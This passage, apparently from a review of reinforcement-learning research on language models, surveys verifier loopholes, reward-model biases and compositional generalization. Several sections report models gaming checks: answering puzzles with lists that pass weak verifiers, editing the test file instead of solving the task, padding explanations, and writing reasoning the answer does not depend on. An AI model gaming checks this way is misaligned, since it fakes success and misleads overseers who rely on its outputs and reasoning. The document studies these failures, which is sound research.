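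The experiment had one run per verifier, on one kind of task. It can't show where GPT-5 Mini's lists came from, because OpenAI has not published the model's training tasks or verifiers.

### Inability or incentive?

Helff and colleagues argue that misunderstanding the task does not explain the lists. GPT-5 Mini at high effort wrote a valid rule for essentially all of the 500 easier tasks, so it could clearly produce the kind of answer the task required. Inability alone doesn't lead to lists either, since GPT-4o solved about 1% of the hardest tasks and never answered with a list.

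But inability is also part of the cause. Models mostly resorted to lists on tasks where finding a rule was hard, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, did so only four times. Most likely, inability and past rewards both contribute. A model that can't find the rule still has to write something, and past rewards influence whether it writes a wrong rule, a list or an admission that it found nothing. The weak verifier rewards only the list, while the renaming verifier rewards none of the three.

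The task's wording leaves a little room for a more charitable reading, in which a model that gives a list may be offering a partial solution. The task asks for a minimal rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, and that captures the underlying pattern. A list meets the first condition but not the second. A user would still need to know that the solution was partial, and a disguised list makes that harder to see.

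It is unclear from the training run whether the model turned to lists because it had stopped improving at finding rules, or whether its progress stopped because lists were enough to pass the checker. The second explanation is plausible because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a task once every rollout passes.

### The right number without the right rows

A verifier that checks only a number can allow even more shortcuts. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two problems where the full solution is a list but the final answer is only the list's length.

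The first problem is to schedule as many activities as possible without overlaps. In one example, five activities run from 4:48 to 6:14, 6:09 to 7:24, 7:13 to 8:23, 7:29 to 9:28 and 8:24 to 10:18. The standard method is to sort the activities by end time, then go down the list and take each one that doesn't overlap with the last one taken. This selects the first, third and fifth, so the answer is 3. The second problem is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a column of numbers. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 it is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is again 3.

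Each problem had between 5 and 16 rows and exactly one best solution, and the test problems differed in length from the training problems. The researchers sampled 256 answers per problem and checked whether the most common answer was right. The table gives the scheduling results in percent.

| What earned the reward | Right number | Right activities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 0.4 |
| The number | 68 | 34 |
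| The exact list of activities | 74 | 72 |
| The list, with partial credit | 75 | 71 |

Rewarding only the number taught the model something about scheduling, because it found the right activities far more often than before. But it named the right activities only half as often as it gave the right number. Rewarding the list closed nearly all of this gap and also made the number correct slightly more often.

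On the subsequence problem, rewarding the number brought no such benefit. The model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave short answers. Its numbers became more reliable, but it remained poor at naming the rows. When the researchers added a small bonus for keeping the reasoning, the answers stayed long and nearly all of them contained Python code, up from 35% before training. The model did not work through the code to get its answer, and it ended up about as accurate as the model with short answers. Rewarding the exact rows raised the share of problems where the model named the right rows from about 8% to 42%.

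Alam and Rastogi looked for a rule of thumb behind the language model's answers by using a random forest, a statistical model built from many decision trees, to predict them from simple features of the column, such as its length and its longest unbroken rise. The features explained none of the variation in the answers before training and 74% of it after training with the reward for the number. The researchers see this as a sign that training strengthened heuristics.

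The prediction test alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. Some of the features are themselves good approximations of the correct length, so a perfect solver's answers would be predictable too. The models rewarded for exact rows or partial credit were even more predictable, at 78% and 84%, although they were much better at finding the rows. The gap between numbers and rows is better evidence for a heuristic. But a model that gets no reward for the rows isn't trained to write them out carefully, even if it can find them.

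In the scheduling problem, the models often began by listing the activities in sorted order. After training on the exact list, this sorted list was completely correct only 2% of the time, yet the final schedule was usually right. A sorting mistake may not matter if it affects only activities that the schedule leaves out, so the 2% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. But the gap between the accuracy of the sorted lists and that of the schedules is large enough to suggest that the models did not rely on the sorting they wrote down. Hints that described the standard method also made no significant difference.

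Rewarding only the sorting step led the model to give the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. After 30 training steps of this, switching to the reward for the number no longer helped, even on the training problems. Checking one step of a task can therefore create a new shortcut if the model can pass the check without finishing the task.

### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

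If a model can write a sorted list and then not use it, its reasoning may not reliably show how it reached the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed two measures of this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first, causal importance of reasoning, cuts off the model's reasoning after k tokens and makes the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The score is

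CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, which is zero when they are equal. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, the score is 0, because the reasoning changed nothing. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the very end and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.53 (with logarithms to base 2).

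The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning to the answer. The researchers remove the answer from the text and ask another language model to infer it, once with the original question and once without. The score is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't. Neither measure requires the reasoning to be correct, because a model can depend heavily on a bad argument and a reader can follow that argument to the same wrong answer.

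Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency in 17. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was practically fixed before it started to reason. On a number puzzle, one Llama model ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions instead of writing any reasoning. The early *Logic-RL* models had done nearly the same thing.

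On many of these tasks, the model didn't need to reason in writing. The researchers also trained models to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended low, these models did about as well as those trained to reason, and were 5 points more accurate on average. Where at least one score had ended high, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. Low scores may therefore mean that the model can do the task in one step, and don't prove that it found a loophole. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the answers depended on surface patterns.

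Outcome rewards can also strengthen the link between reasoning and answer. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Among the 40 tasks, causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Outcome rewards seem to make the answer depend on the reasoning when the model can't earn the reward without it.

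Fine-tuning the model on even a few good examples before the reward training raised causal importance and sufficiency on eight tasks where both had been close to zero. The examples were worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.65 with 64 examples, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without this step. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

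Yu and colleagues then did without examples and added one of the two scores to the reward:

R = R_outcome + α × SR, or R = R_outcome + β × CIR

Adding either reward generally raised both scores, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained under a stricter version of the score that removes such copies. The causal reward may also be exploitable, since a model could raise that score by delaying its decision without reasoning any better. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model started near zero accuracy, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

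A model that settles on an answer too early may be taking a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models in deliberately flawed setups, such as one whose verifier accepted any multiple of 5 as well as the correct answer. They measured how confident the models were in their answers at each stage of the reasoning. When an answer passed only because of a flaw, the model was usually confident in it early on. With the flawed mathematics verifier, early confidence ranked a random shortcut answer above a random honest one about nine times in ten. GPT-4o, reading only the written reasoning, was much less reliable at telling them apart.

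The lists of trains may not follow this pattern. GPT-5 Mini wrote more of them when it thought for longer, so it may have settled on a list only after failing to find a rule. A test based on early confidence would then miss the shortcut, but the renaming test would still catch it.

### Better checks and their own loopholes

A verifier that checks the reasons for an answer can be too lenient in the same way as one that checks only the answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using computer-access policies that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A program can check all 124,416 possible requests to find exactly which features determine each decision. The language model had to explain decisions, and its true score depended on whether it cited those features and no others.

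Before the reward training, the model's average score on unfamiliar policies was 0.731. Training with the exact check as the reward raised it to 0.871. A more lenient check tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model trained with it learned to pass by citing nearly everything. In one explanation it named eight features when three would have been enough. These explanations averaged 0.940 on the lenient check, while their true score fell to 0.667. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the lenient check always produced worse results than the exact one, though the difference varied widely.

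Rewarding only the decision did not cause this padding, but it also helped little. The model could already make the decisions correctly, so nearly all its rollouts earned the full reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The true score ended at 0.714.

Proofs in formal logic can also be checked exactly. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a statement is true, false or undecidable from given premises. For each problem, the model writes a proof of the statement, a proof of its opposite and an explanation of why neither might follow. The proof checker Lean tests the two proofs, and each part of the text earns its own reward on top of the one for the final answer. *VeriLogic* reports average gains of 1.8 to 6.4% over the strongest alternatives on six logic benchmarks, depending on the model. The system can also repair rejected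 proofs at test time, so some of the gain may not come from training. Lean can confirm only that a proof follows from the formal premises, so a valid proof can still support the wrong answer if the translation from ordinary language is wrong.

Stricter checks can also reject correct answers, which penalizes the model for sound work. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) proposes a test for this that works much like the renaming of trains. The tester changes a correct answer in a way that can't make it wrong. A verifier that rejects the changed answer is certainly mistaken, so no human or stronger model has to judge the case.

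Examples of good work may help when nobody can write an exact check. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), models solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and could also edit the file that tested it. When the test result was the only reward, the model stopped solving the puzzles and edited the file instead. When the researchers added a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations, cheating stayed minimal and accuracy was close to that of a model trained with a perfect verifier. This worked even though 10% of the demonstrations contained the cheat, but the researchers caution that the method depends on demonstrations that show the desired behaviour.

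## Rewards learned from human preferences

A program can check a schedule or a formal proof, but not whether a letter of condolence is good. For requests like that, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between answers. That reward model can learn to favor surface patterns in the answers.

### From choices to scores

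The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person chose. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r. As Lambert explains, the standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

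P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% probability. Training minimizes the average of −log P, where P is the probability assigned to the answer that people chose.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and care only about correctness. In 60 pairs only the long answer is correct, and in 20 only the short one is. In the other 20 the answers are equally good, and the annotators choose each kind ten times. The long answer therefore wins 70 times. A reward model that can't judge correctness can still lower its loss by using length. Its loss is lowest when it gives the long answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred, which requires scoring that answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the short one. Every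 long answer then scores 0.85 more than every short one, even if the extra length is padding.

A reward model that judged correctness perfectly would not need length to predict the label here, but real reward models judge correctness imperfectly, so length can still help them.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. At its optimum, training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. With β = 0.2, a model that wrote long answers half the time before training would write them about 99% of the time afterward. Annotators had chosen the long answers only 70% of the time, and only because they were more often correct.

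### Rewarding length alone

An early experiment showed how much of RLHF's measured benefit could come from answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of prompts, using either an ordinary reward model or a reward based only on how close the answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before reward training. Models trained with the ordinary reward won 58%, 58% and 63% of the comparisons on the three sets, and those trained with the length reward won 56%, 59% and 64%.

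The simulated annotators may have favoured length, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the win rates were 48%, 57% and 52%, even though these answers were longer than those from the length reward on two of the three sets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model made its answers longer with more descriptive text.

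### Rewriting one feature at a time

Longer answers may also be better, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that length causes the score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared versions of the same answer that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair.

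The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a popular open collection of preference pairs. On average, the models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. They chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time (47.5%), but still more than twice as often as people did (20.9%).

The reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. But three general language models that the researchers used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

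Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of this disagreement is due to noise in the human votes. The reported agreement rate for length implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six, so the overall rates are more reliable than the verdicts on individual pairs.

The training data contained similar but often weaker tendencies. In the researchers' sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the same comparison for jargon, they chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, which would justify a lead of only 0.18 in the example above. People disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers, so it may have been a sign of expertise in the original data, much as length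 was a sign of correctness in the example.

Reward models may also learn little from the later parts of an answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on only the first 40% of each answer in the Skywork dataset. It ranked 76.35% of the pairs in a standard test correctly, slightly more than the 75.85% for a model trained on full answers. The better answer may often be recognizable from its opening, but the result also means that noticing a mistake near the end does little to improve a model's score on this test.

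### Correcting the scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by fine-tuning them on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. To make each pair, they took two answers that both lacked the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the improvement was statistically clear only for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement about lists and flattery rose slightly, though within the margin of error. Some increase would make sense, because the new pairs taught the models to avoid these two features, which they had not been favoring too often.

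Overcorrection also seems to have affected newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy correct one. An older model scored wordy answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that bias, scored them lower, and sometimes rated a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

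Fein and colleagues then changed the reward models' internal states directly. They averaged the states for wordy answers and for concise ones, took the difference as a direction p of length 1, and replaced each state h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of the state that lies along p. This reduced the length bias in both kinds of model with little loss of general accuracy. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to arithmetic questions, their average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because it also removed useful agreement.

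A correction to the reward can fix the problem it targets and still make other behavior worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When trained without the penalty, the model kept its original confidence and accuracy. Each setting had four runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

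Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one feature from the reward shifts optimization pressure to other features that correlate with it. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish this shift from a real correction, because the trained model will write different answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They propose training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring several features of the resulting answers, along with correctness.

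In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalized several correlations at once and brought those between reward and length, tone and flattery close to zero. Yet their model ranked only 46.9% of pairs correctly on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer. This is below chance, so a near-zero correlation overall doesn't prevent style from outweighing correctness in particular cases. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted each training pair based on its measured effect on the bias, which raised a reward model's accuracy on the same hard part by 14.2 points. The reweighting also had a side effect on some safety questions, which they traced to a small class of training pairs.

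### The wording of the question

Most of these tests vary the style of the answer to a fixed question, whereas tests of token bias vary the wording of the question. The two kinds of dependence can occur separately, since a model could pad every answer and still solve a knights-and-knaves puzzle whatever the speakers' names are.

Surface features of the question and of the answer also affect the preference formula differently. If a reward model added 2 points to every answer to a question about Taylor Swift, the difference in score between any two answers to the same question would not change, and neither would the ideal result of training. A surface feature of the question matters only if it changes which answer gets the higher score.

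A user's mistaken suggestion can lead a reward model to favour a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer proposed by the user. The five models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Flattery may not explain all of these errors. The oldest model chose the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so the added text seems to have made it less accurate whether or not the suggestion was right.

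Few, if any, experiments train a language model on preferences alone and compare how it handles reworded logic problems before and after, so it is largely untested whether preference training makes models more or less sensitive to wording. The closest is *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on three biases known from psychology. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Fine-tuning on instructions or human feedback introduced these biases or made them stronger.

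That comparison combines preference training with other kinds of fine-tuning, and the models are now old. A bias may also stay hidden until a model follows the task well enough to give a clear answer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) makes the related point that a higher bias score after instruction tuning doesn't prove that the tuning created the bias.

### Crossing prompts with rewards

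RLHF and RLVR usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They used the same algorithm to train each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that never saw the reference answers. Chat requests have no reference answers, so they could only be paired with the reward model.

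The table gives scores in percent. HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns are win rates against versions of GPT-4 on open-ended requests, as judged by another language model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
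| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference on mathematics and programming. The chat copy nearly matched the mathematics copy on MATH-500, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Both the prompts and the reward mattered on open-ended requests, where the reward model helped much more when the prompts left room for different kinds of answer.

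Yin and colleagues conclude that training improved the models' reasoning. Reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20%, while answers with sound reasoning but a faulty format were already rare before training. But they counted endless repetition, stray formatting tokens and answers that only restated the problem as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer properly.

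The experiment also lacks a copy trained with random rewards, which had produced large gains in an earlier Qwen model. If the gains here arose the same way, scores would be similar whatever the prompts or reward, as they were. Two other results fit this explanation. About 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise HumanEval to 83.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained much less. Its MATH-500 score rose from 43.6% to 46.8% with the mathematics verifier and to 47.2% with chat prompts. Without a random-reward control, the similar scores don't show that a preference reward teaches mathematics as well as a verifier does.

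The advantage on open-ended requests is harder to explain this way, because it depended on the reward and also appeared in the Llama model. The chat copy wrote longer answers than the mathematics copy, but it still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after a statistical correction for length and formatting. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but still ranked the chat copy higher. Human ratings would be a better test, because both judges may share a bias toward vague or flattering answers, which Bharadwaj and colleagues had found in other language models used as judges.

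Yin and colleagues also trained a copy first on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model. It reached 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, but it had twice as much training as the copies in the table. Another copy, trained with the reward model on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts, had the same amount of training as those in the table and reached 78.6% and 76.6%. None of the tests reworded a problem while keeping its logic, so the experiment measures transfer between kinds of task and does not show whether either reward reduces dependence on the wording of a question.

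## Composing and inverting string functions

String functions allow a cleaner test of transfer than mathematics or chat, because experimenters can decide which skills a model has before reward training begins. Suppose that f doubles the last letter of a string and g reverses the string. Then f turns "lamp" into "lampp", and g turns that into "ppmal", so the answer to g(f("lamp")) is "ppmal". Applying g first gives "pmall" instead. Composing functions is a separate skill, because the solver has to start with the inner function and pass its result to the outer one. Applying f again to the first example makes a three-function problem, f(g(f("lamp"))), whose answer is "ppmall". An unfamiliar pair of functions is a new combination of skills, and an extra function adds a step, so both are structural changes.

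### Reward training on pairs of functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless labels such as func_16. In the first stage, they gave the model each function's code and had it write out solutions to problems that each applied one function to one string. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorize what each label stood for.

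In the second stage, the prompts contained only the labels. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained on problems from one and tested on problems from the other. They trained one copy of the model with RL on single functions and another with RL on pairs, rewarding correct outputs in both cases. They trained a third copy on pairs by rejection-sampled fine-tuning, using its own correct answers as training data over several rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

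| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |

RL that included pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. The test functions had not appeared in the second stage, so memorized answers for particular pairs can't explain these results.

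The copy trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs. It solved fewer, so its difficulty was with composition. A language model's classification of the answers to three-function problems supports this. The copy trained with RL on pairs never ignored the composition, and its most common failure was a mistake within a single function. The other copies ignored the composition in more than half of their answers and misread the nesting in over a third.

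Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model a new skill, but RL on pairs of functions may partly have restored a tendency that the first stage of training had suppressed. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested function calls, and the first stage then trained the model on 116,000 answers that applied only one function.

The comparison with imitation has the same weakness as the one in *Logic-RL*, because the third copy learned from samples produced by a model that rarely solved such problems. RL beat self-imitation here, but this doesn't show that it beats every kind of SFT.

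Extra attempts had the same effect as in Zhang and colleagues' tiny models. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with a copy trained on single functions and pairs as both got more attempts. On five-function problems, the copy's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with about 1,000. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the growing lead, because there are so many possible output strings.

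Training on strings also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 13 from 3, 7 and 18 with 18/3 + 7. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks by fine-tuning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. This rose to 20% after RL on single string functions and to 35% after RL on single functions and pairs. The small gain from single functions alone shows that reward training in general accounts for little of the improvement. But a model that had learned to compose strings without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely at Countdown. That is surprising for a general assistant model, and it may be another sign that the first stage had narrowed what the model could do.

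### Chained problems in a small number system

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found no such effect in *Select and Improve*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on finite-field arithmetic, which here uses only the numbers 0 to 10. Any result outside that range becomes its remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 6 = 2. Each problem gives the numbers new labels, such as e9 for 2. An evaluation problem asks for the result of a series of steps, and an inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number.

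Some problems were compositions, in which one part needs the answer to another. For example, part 1 might ask for 7 + 6, which is 2, and part 2 might ask which number gives 10 when multiplied by the answer to part 1. That number is 5.

One version of the model first imitated solutions to ordinary problems with two to five steps. A second version also trained on two-part compositions. Both then received RL on compositions with three to five parts. The second version improved substantially, while the first did not improve, although it had learned the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch, which they note conflicts with the string experiment.

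The results were similar for solution methods. Suppose that adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, modulo 11. Working backward, the solver subtracts 1 to get 2, then subtracts 3 to get 10. Working forward, the solver adds the steps together and solves x + 4 = 3. One version of the model imitated forward solutions, another imitated backward solutions, and a third imitated a random mixture. The table shows their percent accuracy on problems with six to nine steps, before and after RL on problems of that length.

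| Solutions imitated | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

When the model had both methods available, it learned through RL to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. When it had only one, RL improved its use of that method on the problems the method suited, but the model never learned the other. The scores of about 11% are close to the 9% expected from random guessing among 11 numbers.

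### Single operations and whole sequences

The choice between single skills and compositions also matters in tasks closer to ordinary programming. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. One task is to take the list [1, 2, 3] and insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from 0. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. A single-operation task would stop after the first insertion.

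The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on single operations improved little or not at all on sequences. The copy trained on sequences improved greatly on sequences and did about as well on single operations as the first copy. Two other models showed the same asymmetry on tasks that mixed insertions and deletions.

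He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. Let ε be the error rate on single operations and T the number of operations in a sequence. Then

P(the sequence fails) ≤ C × ε

where C measures how poorly the single-operation training covers the situations that arise in a sequence. C is at least T, because every operation is a chance to fail. With ε = 1%, T = 30 and the best possible coverage, the bound is 30%, and independent errors would make 26% of the sequences fail. Poor coverage makes the guarantee weaker. If the sequences often switch between insertion and deletion, or combine results from separate branches of a calculation, the model may face situations that single operations never produced.

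If a mistake in the first operation always makes the final answer wrong, a model can't get the first operation wrong more often than it gets the whole sequence wrong. Good performance on sequences therefore implies good performance on similar single operations.

Two features of the experiment probably enlarge the asymmetry. Equal numbers of training steps don't provide equal practice, because one sequence contains many operations. For the hardest kind of composition, which requires merging results from several branches, all the models already solved nearly every single-operation task, so the copy trained on single-operation tasks may have had little left to learn.

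Sequences weren't enough when a task needed a skill the model had never practised. The gains were modest on tasks that added extra dimensions, or that described the operations as a story about clinic appointments or travel between galaxies.

### New expression shapes and linked mathematics problems

Longer problems and new combinations usually occur together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown puzzles to separate the two. They classified solutions by shape, so that 18/3 + 7 has the shape A/B + C. The training puzzles had three or four numbers, and they removed this shape and all its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D, from that set. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the remaining puzzles.

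Before training, the model could write expressions of the missing shapes but almost never used them on puzzles that required them, even with 512 times the training budget. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the missing shapes correctly, first with three numbers and later with four. These shapes are new combinations at a familiar length, so the model can't have produced them just by repeating a known step more often.

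A shape is hard to remove completely, however. For example, 4, 5 and 12 make 8 as 5 × 4 − 12 but also as 12/4 + 5, so a puzzle intended for one shape can reward a solution with another. This possible leak doesn't affect the test with longer puzzles, in which the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles with 32 attempts.

Expressions that divide one number by a group of three remained difficult. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8/(3 − 8/3), where the solver has to write the first division sign before working out the long expression that follows it. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote an expression of this shape, it was correct 61% of the time, compared with 77% for a group of three divided by one number and 88% for one pair divided by another. Park and colleagues call the need to plan ahead a fundamental barrier, but it shrinks with model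 size. The 7-billion-parameter model was correct 80%, 83% and 91% of the time on the same three shapes.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics in *Composition-RL*. They let X be the answer to one problem, defined Y as, say, 6 less than X, and put Y in place of a number in a second problem. They linked easy problems to make harder ones because, after 50 steps of ordinary reward training, more than half of the training problems were ones that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in every rollout and could no longer learn from.

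The 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-problem chains after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. Training on linked pairs also helped larger models. However, if errors were independent, raising accuracy on each problem from about 74% to 89% would produce the smaller model's gain, so that model may have become better at solving individual problems, at passing results from one problem to the next, or both.

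The benefit of training on linked pairs of problems seems to depend on having to find the intermediate result and use it. With 12,000 training prompts, the average score on six benchmarks was 28.1% after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on linked pairs. In the control experiments, the score was only 24.8% when the researchers put the same pairs side by side without linking them, and 28.0% when they also gave the model the answer to the first problem. Only 0.43% of the rollouts they analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate result, so rewarding the final answer to a linked pair also checks the intermediate step.

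### Why the experiments disagree

The main disagreement is over whether reward training can start composition off in a model that has only practised single skills. Training on single skills is rarely enough, as *OMEGA* (2025) also found in mathematics. But the string experiment and the finite-field experiment reached opposite conclusions about what rewards on composed problems can do. They differ in several ways that could matter:

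| | String functions | Finite-field arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Fine-tuning before RL | 116,000 of the model's own solutions | 2,048 solutions in a fixed format |
| Composed problems in RL | two functions | three to five parts |
| Number of RL problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | none | yes |
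| Chance of a correct blind guess | practically zero | 1 in 11 |

The length of the composed problems is the most likely cause. The string model started RL on pairs of functions, the shortest possible compositions. It could already solve about 5% of three-function problems, so a group of 16 rollouts on one of those would contain at least one success about 56% of the time, and pairs would have been easier still. The finite-field model had to start with problems of at least three parts.

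*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with chains of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. When the model first imitated composed solutions, it reached about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another, and RL then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%. Most of the improvement came from imitation, but RL added to it once correct rollouts were common enough.

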